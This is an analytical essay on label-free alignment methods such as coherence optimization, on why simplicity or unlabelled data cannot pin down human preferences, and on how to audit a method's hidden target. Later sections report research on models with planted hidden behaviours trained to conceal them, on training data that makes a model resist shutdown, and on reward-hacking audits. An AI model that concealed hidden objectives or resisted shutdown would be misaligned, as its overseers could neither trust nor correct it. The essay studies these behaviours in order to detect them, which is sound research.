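Qiu and colleagues discuss the worry that their method could settle on a coherent set of false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining already makes most such sets improbable. Their guarantee requires the true answers as a whole to be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior, though the prior need not favour the truth on every question. If this condition fails, the method may end up with coherent falsehoods.

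On morality, they suggest that people came to see slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with the principle of innate human rights. But a society can also remove that inconsistency by denying that the principle applies to enslaved people, as many defenders of slavery did. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders might well find this solution more probable than abolition. To prefer abolition, it needs a prior that gives more weight to equal rights than to the institution of slavery.

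For developers who care about values, Qiu and colleagues propose using a model already trained to behave well as the prior, because deception would be improbable under that model and so have a long description. The preferences of whoever trained the model then determine the target. Qiu and colleagues also warn that a small error in the prior has only a modest effect on accuracy but can have an arbitrarily large one on alignment if the prior supplies the values.

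### What the experiments with priors measured

Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of prior from the Qwen3 family: base models, chat models trained on human preferences, and models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers. They had each prior score the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions, then checked whether the models with more coherent answers also ranked higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. As the priors grew, the trend in agreement between coherence scores and LMArena rankings was most favourable for base models and least favourable for chat models.

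The paper concludes that preference training makes coherence a worse guide to truth. However, LMArena measures what its users like, so the experiment tests agreement with human preferences rather than accuracy. Oddly, priors trained on human preferences did worst on this test. The experiment also used only eight models, so a correlation of −0.7 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about zero to −0.94.

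Another experiment is better evidence about truth. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, some honestly and some under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the score measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another.

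So coherence among answers can provide information about truth that the plausibility of a single answer doesn't. We would expect this in mathematics, where a correct method for one problem often helps with the next. It is less clear that honest answers about politeness or loyalty would support one another in this way.

A third experiment tracked the style of answers instead of their accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional answers, while the emotional answers hardly changed. By the end, an answer about photosynthesis contained the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

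The researchers admit that they picked one of the clearest cases and that two other set-ups gave less consistent results. But nobody had asked for a sacred tone, and the scientific questions outnumbered the emotional ones three to one. Perhaps the emotional style won because it is more uniform, as with the mayonnaise.

### Why simplicity cannot identify what a person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a simplicity prior is not enough to work out a person's preferences from their behaviour. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for a more neutral prior if a pretrained one brings in other people's values, since scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data.

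They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work backwards. Consider somebody who smokes every day:

| Planner | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always does what the person wants | Wants to smoke | Smokes |
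| Always does the opposite of what the person wants | Wants not to smoke | Smokes |
| Ignores what the person wants | Wants nothing | Smokes |
| Usually sensible, but weak against addiction | Wants to quit | Smokes |

Asking the smoker doesn't settle the matter, because the answer is more behaviour, and a suitable planner can account for it too. In general, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

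To see whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The first three rows of the table are among the simplest explanations by this measure, because a short program can construct each directly from the behaviour. The realistic explanation in the last row must specify how strong the addiction is and when it determines the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are more complex, though they don't prove it.

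Even if the realistic explanation were simple, simplicity couldn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, and adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation are short. Anyone who designed a language to favour the realistic explanation would put their own judgment into it.

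They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests.

The argument about opposites applies almost unchanged to the sign of a probe, and it also applies to community votes. Treating an upvote as approval assumes a planner under which people upvote what they approve of, but some people upvote to support a friend.

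ICM could still work despite this result, because a pretrained model's prior is much richer than simplicity. Its training text is full of people explaining that somebody smokes because of an addiction and really wants to quit, and the model can learn these assumptions and apply them sensibly. But they are the normative assumptions of the people who wrote the text, and a different body of text could have taught the model others.

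### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the right features

A similar problem affects methods that look for meaningful directions in data. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to train networks to learn *disentangled* representations, in which each coordinate stands for one factor behind the data, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unsupervised learning cannot do this without assumptions about both the method and the data.

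The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose that replies differ in honesty h and kindness k, and that both are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Define two new quantities:

u = (h + k)/√2 and v = (h − k)/√2.

u and v are also independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Changing honesty changes both of them, so they are completely entangled with the original factors. But a process that starts with u and v and converts them back into honesty and kindness produces exactly the same replies. The replies alone therefore cannot determine whether an algorithm should recover "honesty" and "kindness" or "honest and kind" and "more honest than kind". For factors with other distributions, one can transform each into a bell curve, mix them as above, and transform the results back.

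Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem. When probes were trained on identical data, some found the correct topic and others found Alice's mistake.

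Principal component analysis would not help with u and v, because every direction in this example has the same variance. If honesty varied more than kindness, the first component would be honesty, but that choice would depend on the composition of the data. A developer could make kindness the first component instead by adding replies that vary widely in kindness.

The theorem allows for success in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later account of the same work, explains that real data may have a structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. The theorem applies to methods that use only the data. ICM also uses the words in its prompt, whose associations can distinguish honesty from kindness. Steering by largest effect doesn't use such words during the search, so it is closer to the theorem's setting, although a trained network's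 later layers already respond more strongly to some directions than to others.

### Reflective equilibrium and bad starting points

Qiu and colleagues compare the result of their procedure to *reflective equilibrium*, a method the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for general principles that fit them. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, the person may revise either one, and continues until they all agree. For example, somebody who believes that lying is always wrong but approves of a lie that saves a refugee can add an exception to the principle or decide that the lie was wrong.

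Gibbs sampling also revises each answer in view of the others. But Rawls wanted people to start from *considered* judgments, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. A pretrained model's training text includes many judgments by angry and badly informed people. Coherence optimization also doesn't require anyone to accept its result, whereas in reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, even the most elegant theory has no influence unless it convinces the person deliberating.

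The main objection is that many incompatible sets of beliefs are coherent. A consistent racist can bring principles and judgments into agreement as well as a consistent egalitarian can. People's conclusions then depend on their starting beliefs, and someone may be calm, informed and sincere but still badly mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kelly and McGrath (2010) for the strict remedy of excluding unjustified beliefs from the start.

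Defenders of the method mostly reject this remedy, because deciding what counts as justified is itself part of the reflection. They have other replies:

- *More of the starting points should have support from outside.* Baumberger and Brun require that enough of the final beliefs have some credibility that doesn't come from coherence.
- *Reflection can change the starting points.* In *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields, and may give up even strong convictions. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which adjusting beliefs and theory to each other can improve the beliefs.
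- *The critics misunderstand the method.* *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) gives this answer to the charge that the method is only a refined kind of navel-gazing.

For label-free methods, the demand for outside credibility is the most useful of these replies. A model's prior has such credibility in mathematics because people have checked many of the results in its training text, and bridges tend to fail when the calculations behind them are wrong. Moral text has been through fewer such tests. Some moral beliefs rest on facts, such as whether animals feel pain, and new evidence can correct them. Others, such as beliefs about how much an animal's pain matters compared with a person's, have no obvious test of this kind.

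Considering more facts or principles may rule out some coherent sets of beliefs, just as adding logical rules reduced the 1,024 labellings to 768, but there is no proof that only one set would remain. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their method has a unique best equilibrium.

Coherence can also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed safeguard called the independence constraint. It requires that a background theory supporting a principle not rest on the same judgments as the principle. ICM has no such safeguard, so two wordings of the same false claim can support each other's labels.

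### Human labels also need a prior

None of this shows that training on human labels would be more neutral. A rater's choice between two responses is behaviour, so the argument about planners and rewards also applies to it. A developer who treats the choice as a preference assumes that the rater read both responses, understood the question and answered sincerely.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's judgments depend on who they are and how they are asked. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. The order of questions can also change how people describe their values. The wording of a task and the choice of respondents therefore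 help settle the target of a labelled dataset too.

Small groups of raters also miss common views. If 30% of a population holds a view, the chance that none of four randomly chosen raters holds it is 0.7⁴ = 24%. For a view held by 10%, the chance is 66%. A pretrained model was trained on text by millions of people, including many who hold these views. On the Alpaca test, its labels were better training data than a single annotator's.

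*Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* makes a similar argument in moral philosophy. It recommends taking judgments about cases from public opinion rather than from philosophers, whose judgments are more likely to reflect principles they already defend. Professional raters who follow a company's guidelines may have the same problem, because their labels partly repeat the guidelines.

Still, a broad prior may not be representative. It gives more weight to people who write more, and the weak results for Nigeria in the persona experiments suggest that it barely represents some populations. ICM and training on votes can also discard the prior's breadth, because they keep only one answer to each question.

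Hiring more human raters reduces error if their mistakes are independent, whereas more labels from the same model repeat its misconceptions. Developers can also ask raters for their reasons or compare raters from different countries.

Labelled training also relies on the pretrained prior. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons must score millions of responses that no rater has seen, and it generalises to them using what the base model already learned. In the formula with L and N, ten times as many labels make up for a description about ten times as long, so labels reduce the prior's influence without removing it. Labels help most on questions where the prior is poor, which may be why four survey answers helped so much with Nigeria.

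## How to find and test a method's hidden target

Human labels and label-free methods both rest on checkable assumptions. To check a label-free method, an auditor mostly changes one thing, reruns the method and looks at which labels change. Much of this can be done without knowing the correct answers.

### Listing the choices

The first step is to list everything the developer decided before training: the exact prompt, the base model, the examples and how the developer selected them, the consistency rule, the layer, the settings and the random seed. Small details of the prompt belong on the list because they may change the accuracy. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, Shrivastava and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 75% with the plain prompt, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect differences in prompt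 format. With many correctly labelled examples in the prompt, they measured about 78%, while Wen and colleagues had reported 80%. A label-free method therefore had a gap of about 3 points to close in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments and about 15 in Wen and colleagues'.

The auditor next lists every use of reference labels, including uses that don't look like training. A developer may have used them to choose the layer, the sign, the prompt or when to stop, or to discard a run that seemed to have failed. For each use, the auditor asks whether the developer could have made the same choice on a task without labels. Picking the best of 32 layers and two signs means choosing among 64 probes, which takes at most six bits from the labels. That is very little compared with 2,000 labels, but it can be enough to pick a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks political leaning.

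The developer should write both lists before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to describe the prompt that worked best as the obvious one. Canavan and colleagues set a similar rule for their experiments. During training, only the comparison models that served as ceilings could use information about the misleading features in the data, the share of correct claims, or which items had a definite answer.

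### Changing one choice at a time

The auditor then reruns the method several times, changing one choice each time, and records which labels flip and not just how many, because 50 flips spread over all topics mean something different from 50 that all concern religion. The auditor changes the random seed first, to see how many labels flip when nothing meaningful has changed.

| Change | What flipped labels suggest | What the test can miss |
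|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Noise, or several solutions that fit about equally well | A solution that none of the seeds reached |
| Task wording | Labels that depend on the associations of a word | An assumption that all the wordings share |
| Base model | Labels that come from one model's training | Beliefs that are common in most training text |
| Mix of data | Labels that depend on what else is in the collection | A misleading feature present in every mix |
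| Consistency rule | Labels that the rule decided, perhaps through a leak | Mistakes that are consistent with one another |

Labels that stay the same under every change may still be wrong. Two base models trained on much of the same internet text can share a misconception, and rewording the task may not remove it.

Changing one choice at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of choices, such as a new wording that matters only with a particular base model. With five choices and two options for each, the basic audit takes six runs and testing every combination takes 32. An auditor who can't do all 32 can at least test the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

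### Planted features and preferences the method cannot know

Farquhar and colleagues recommend sanity checks that use modified prompts and score methods on features other than knowledge. Scoring other features is important because low accuracy on the intended task shows only that a method failed. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", the methods had low accuracy on the film reviews, and measuring how well the same probes predicted the added word showed that they had found that word instead.

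The auditor assigns the planted feature at random so that it is unrelated to the correct answers. It makes sense to start with a meaningless feature and move on to realistic ones. Farquhar and colleagues started with random words, then used a stated opinion, and then an opinion that the model had to infer.

In that last experiment, the researchers chose the probe's sign using only texts that weren't about companies, which Alice classified correctly, and then scored the company texts. If they had chosen it on the company texts, a probe that always gave Alice's wrong answer would have looked perfect. Accuracy alone was still not enough to reveal the whole problem. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, but a plot of the activations showed clusters that also matched Alice's answers, so the methods might have followed those answers under slightly different conditions.

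A planted feature shows only whether the labels follow that feature, so labels that ignore a professor's opinion may still follow punctuation. The auditor should also check that the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set out to test its method on models that others had trained to have a hidden behaviour. It first required each model to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 of 13 models passed. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planting failed, not that the audit did.

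A label-free method should fail to recover a preference it has no information about, such as the one for poems about the sun. An auditor can also assign the "correct" labels by tossing a coin. The method should match these labels about half the time, and a clearly higher score means the labels have leaked into the training.

A leak may not show up in the average score, though. A consistency rule may use the reference labels to determine which answers to a question must have the same label, as ICM's rule did on TruthfulQA. If those reference labels are set by coin toss, the method still can't distinguish them from their reverse, so its average stays near 50%. But on a question with four answers, a method that obeys the rule gets either all four right or all four wrong. Without a leak, this would happen only 12.5% of the time (2 of 16 cases). The auditor therefore has to look at the scores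 question by question.

### Floors, ceilings and rival solutions

Farquhar and colleagues compared each method with an untrained random probe as a floor and a probe trained on correct labels as a ceiling. The ceiling helps explain failures. On the topic-classification data, all the label-free methods scored around chance with T5, but the labelled probe could solve the task. They concluded that the information was present but not salient enough for the label-free methods to find. But they measured the labelled probe's accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well partly by memorising the examples. A separate test set gives a more reliable ceiling.

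*Worse than Random* (2026) shows the value of a random baseline in another field, unsupervised feature selection, where an algorithm chooses which columns of a dataset to keep without seeing labels. None of the methods compared did significantly better than keeping columns at random, and they were clearly worse more often than clearly better. For ICM, randomly labelled examples in the prompt provide a similar baseline.

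The auditor should also report every run. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, hides what the other runs found. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50, so readers could see that when the random words were added to the topic-classification data, some of Chinchilla's CCS probes found the correct topic and others found the added word.

Since equal accuracy doesn't mean that two runs found the same solution, the auditor should also measure how often they agree. If they are right with probabilities a and b, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on yes-or-no questions with probability

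ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Two binary probes that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples if their errors were independent. Agreement of 99% would mean that they are practically the same solution.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer uses a label-free method to compare 2,000 pairs of replies to people who want advice. The task sentence describes one reply as "more helpful". An auditor changes this to "more supportive" and changes nothing else. The two versions agree on 92% of the pairs, so 160 labels flip. Two runs with the same wording and different seeds disagree on only 30 pairs, so most of the 160 flips are not noise.

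Reading the disputed pairs reveals a theme:

| Question | Pairs | Flipped labels | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user describes a risky plan | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Anything else | 1,800 | 30 | 1.7% |

In each of the 130 pairs, one reply encourages the plan and the other raises an objection. The "helpful" version prefers the objection, and the "supportive" version prefers the encouragement. Assistants trained on the two sets of labels might seem almost identical except when a user mentions wanting to stop taking a medicine.

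The auditor shows the 160 disputed pairs to reviewers without revealing which version chose which reply. The reviewers side with the "helpful" version on 120 pairs and with the "supportive" version on 40. If both versions are right on 90% of the 1,840 pairs where they agree, they share 1,656 correct labels. The "helpful" version then has 1,776 correct labels out of 2,000, or 88.8%, and the "supportive" version has 1,696, or 84.8%. A table of benchmark results would include this 4-point difference but no information about risky plans.

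If the reviewers had chosen at random, we would expect them to pick the "helpful" version about 80 times out of 160, with a standard error of √(160 × 0.25) ≈ 6.3. They picked it 120 times, which is more than six standard errors higher. But that figure could be an average of very different opinions. For example, a panel of doctors might have chosen the "helpful" version 150 times and a panel of counsellors 90 times. The counsellors would then be close to evenly divided, and an auditor who had invited only doctors would have reported near unanimity. The audit should therefore include people with different views and report each panel's figures separately.

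Reviewers also need to see a sample of the pairs on which the versions agree. If they reject 20 of 200 such labels, we can estimate that about 184 of all 1,840 are wrong, which is more than the number of disputed labels. Comparing the versions can't reveal these mistakes, because both versions make them.

Finally, the auditor takes 400 pairs and adds "I hope this helps!" to one randomly chosen reply in each. The method ranks the reply with this sentence higher in 240 pairs, or 60%. If the sentence had no effect, we would expect 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points. The result is four standard errors above chance.

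To see how large the effect is, let s be the share of pairs in which the sentence decides the label, and assume that the remaining pairs split evenly:

s + ½(1 − s) = 0.6, so s = 0.2.

The sentence determines about 80 of the 400 labels. About half of those would have been the same without it, so it changes about 40. The auditor can check this estimate by moving the sentence to the other reply in each pair and rerunning the method, since the labels it determines will move with it. With only 100 pairs, the same 60% would be two standard errors above chance, and an auditor who tested 20 harmless features could expect about one result that extreme by luck.

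### Describing labels in words

An auditor can read 160 disputed pairs but may struggle to spot a theme in many thousands. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that summarises a set of preference labels as a short list of principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm merges similar principles, has a model apply each remaining one to the data, and keeps those that best predict the recorded choices.

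Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments of chatbot replies, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o wrote principles based on 65 pairs, which helped it match 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. So the tool can describe preferences that the model doesn't share, but it loses information, since GPT-4o would have matched about 73% by ignoring the principles and always choosing the reply it would normally reject.

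Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the principles only correlate with the choices and may not be the annotators' reasons, and that several lists can fit the same data equally well. They also find the tool hard to test on labels that match the model's own preferences, because the model predicts these well without any principles. This would be a serious problem with ICM, since its labels come from a language model's preferences. A list of principles could misdescribe the labels and still score highly, because the model applying the list would tend to choose the same labels anyway.

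In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues start from the replies instead. They turn both replies in each pair into vectors and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This yields 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature from a few examples, and another checks the name on new pairs. They then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred over one of equal length.

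The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labels express. If the two replies in every pair are equally formal, nobody can learn a preference about formality from them, with or without human labels. An auditor can run this part of the analysis before any labels exist, to see which targets the data makes possible.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They matched annotators' written reasons for their choices 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected features. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning reply was often toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on a safety test,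 up from 8.9%. Random guessing would score 25%.

Feature names can be misleading. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the vectors are unlikely to represent correctness. The tool might therefore show that a truth probe gives higher scores to confident wording, but it couldn't confirm that the probe detects truth.

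Both teams applied their tools to preference datasets, not to labels from methods such as ICM or density-guided alignment. Density-guided alignment would be easy to test, because one of the seven datasets is the Stanford collection of Reddit replies that Gerard and Volkova used. Movva and colleagues found that voters in that dataset favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 points, and unqualified answers by 8. Repeating the analysis with replies from denser regions in place of the winning replies would show whether typical replies have the same qualities as popular ones.

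Other tools could help with particular steps. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* looks for differences between two collections of text, and found, for example, that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. In the invented example, the same approach could compare the replies preferred under each wording.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) infer a person's preferences from their choices, describe those preferences in sentences and ask the person to edit them. In preregistered experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, the edits improved predictions of further choices. With a label-free method, nobody made the original choices, but a developer could still read such sentences and mark any preferences they never intended. The sentences would leave a lot out, since the ten dimensions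 used for each topic covered only about 14% to 17% of the variation between options.

### Testing the trained model

Even someone who can describe the labels accurately may not be able to predict what a model will learn from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist shutdown. Machine-learning researchers predicted a dataset's effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model reached 86% on the same 64 datasets. Because the search selected for surprising effects, the effects of ordinary data are probably easier to predict.

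A model that reads the data can also miss hidden biases. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o failed to detect biases that the training data would pass on, including an admiration for Ronald Reagan, even though the prompt explained that data can transmit a bias without mentioning it.

The auditor therefore has to test the trained model as well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests work on 56 models that had planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had learned not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while a steering vector for honesty lowered it to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence that the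 agent failed to use.

The best tools helped much less when a model had learned its behaviour from example conversations than when it had learned from documents describing that behaviour. A model trained on labels from a label-free method also learns from examples, so its target may be similarly hard to find. But normally nobody will have trained it to hide that target.

An auditor can also compare a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this turned up words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" in a model with hidden objectives. The words pointed to planted biases. One was that reward models rate recipes higher when they include chocolate. Comparing the "helpful" and "supportive" assistants in the same way might turn up words of warning or encouragement, and would need no reference answers.

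The auditor's prompts and materials also belong on the list of choices, because they can change an audit's score even when the tested model stays the same. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another and further models score the result, in this case for reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model some real software as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models. Giving it records of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised the score for every pair, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this effect remained when they supplied only a summary of the test behind those records.

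### Recording a target and approving it

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) records how each preference label was produced. A language model first assigns attributes to a request and a response, such as the topic, whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the attributes into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which of two responses is better. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored attributes without running the model again.

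The ranking puts helpful answers first, followed by justified refusals, partial answers, unjustified refusals and harmful answers. It is a normative target that people can read and dispute. For instance, someone who thinks a partial answer is better than a justified refusal could see exactly which labels would change if the two swapped places.

Lyu and Rahmani emphasise that the record doesn't show that a label is right. If the model misunderstands a request, the rules turn its mistake into a reproducible label. Gaps in the records can also have a pattern. The model's output was unusable for 8 of 200 test prompts, and all eight were harmful requests about self-harm.

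ICM has no such rules to record. Its documentation would have to include the task sentence, the version of the base model, the consistency rule and the seeds, along with the labels that flipped when each of these changed. Datasheets, a common format for documenting datasets, already include a question about how the labels were produced. For a label-free dataset, a useful answer would also list the wordings that the developer tried and rejected, and name the person who made that choice.

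A well-documented method can still fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it judges code whose bugs are too subtle for any reviewer to find. Its labels may be stable across wordings, seeds and base models, and unaffected by every planted feature, yet still match what an expert would wrongly believe. Reviewers can't settle the disputed cases, because they would make the same mistakes. The auditor can test the method on simpler code, but must assume that the results hold for the harder code. Canavan and colleagues caution that even a method that passes their tests could fail on real tasks for reasons nobody has foreseen.

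When the target is normative, someone still has to choose it after a successful audit. In the invented example, the developer now knows that "helpful" and "supportive" lead to different advice about risky plans. The 120 to 40 vote reflects the opinion of reviewers whom the auditor selected. The developer controls the product and may be liable for its advice, doctors know more about the medical risks, and users have to live with the consequences. All of them could reasonably claim a say. Collecting another 2,000 comparisons would measure their disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't determine who should decide.
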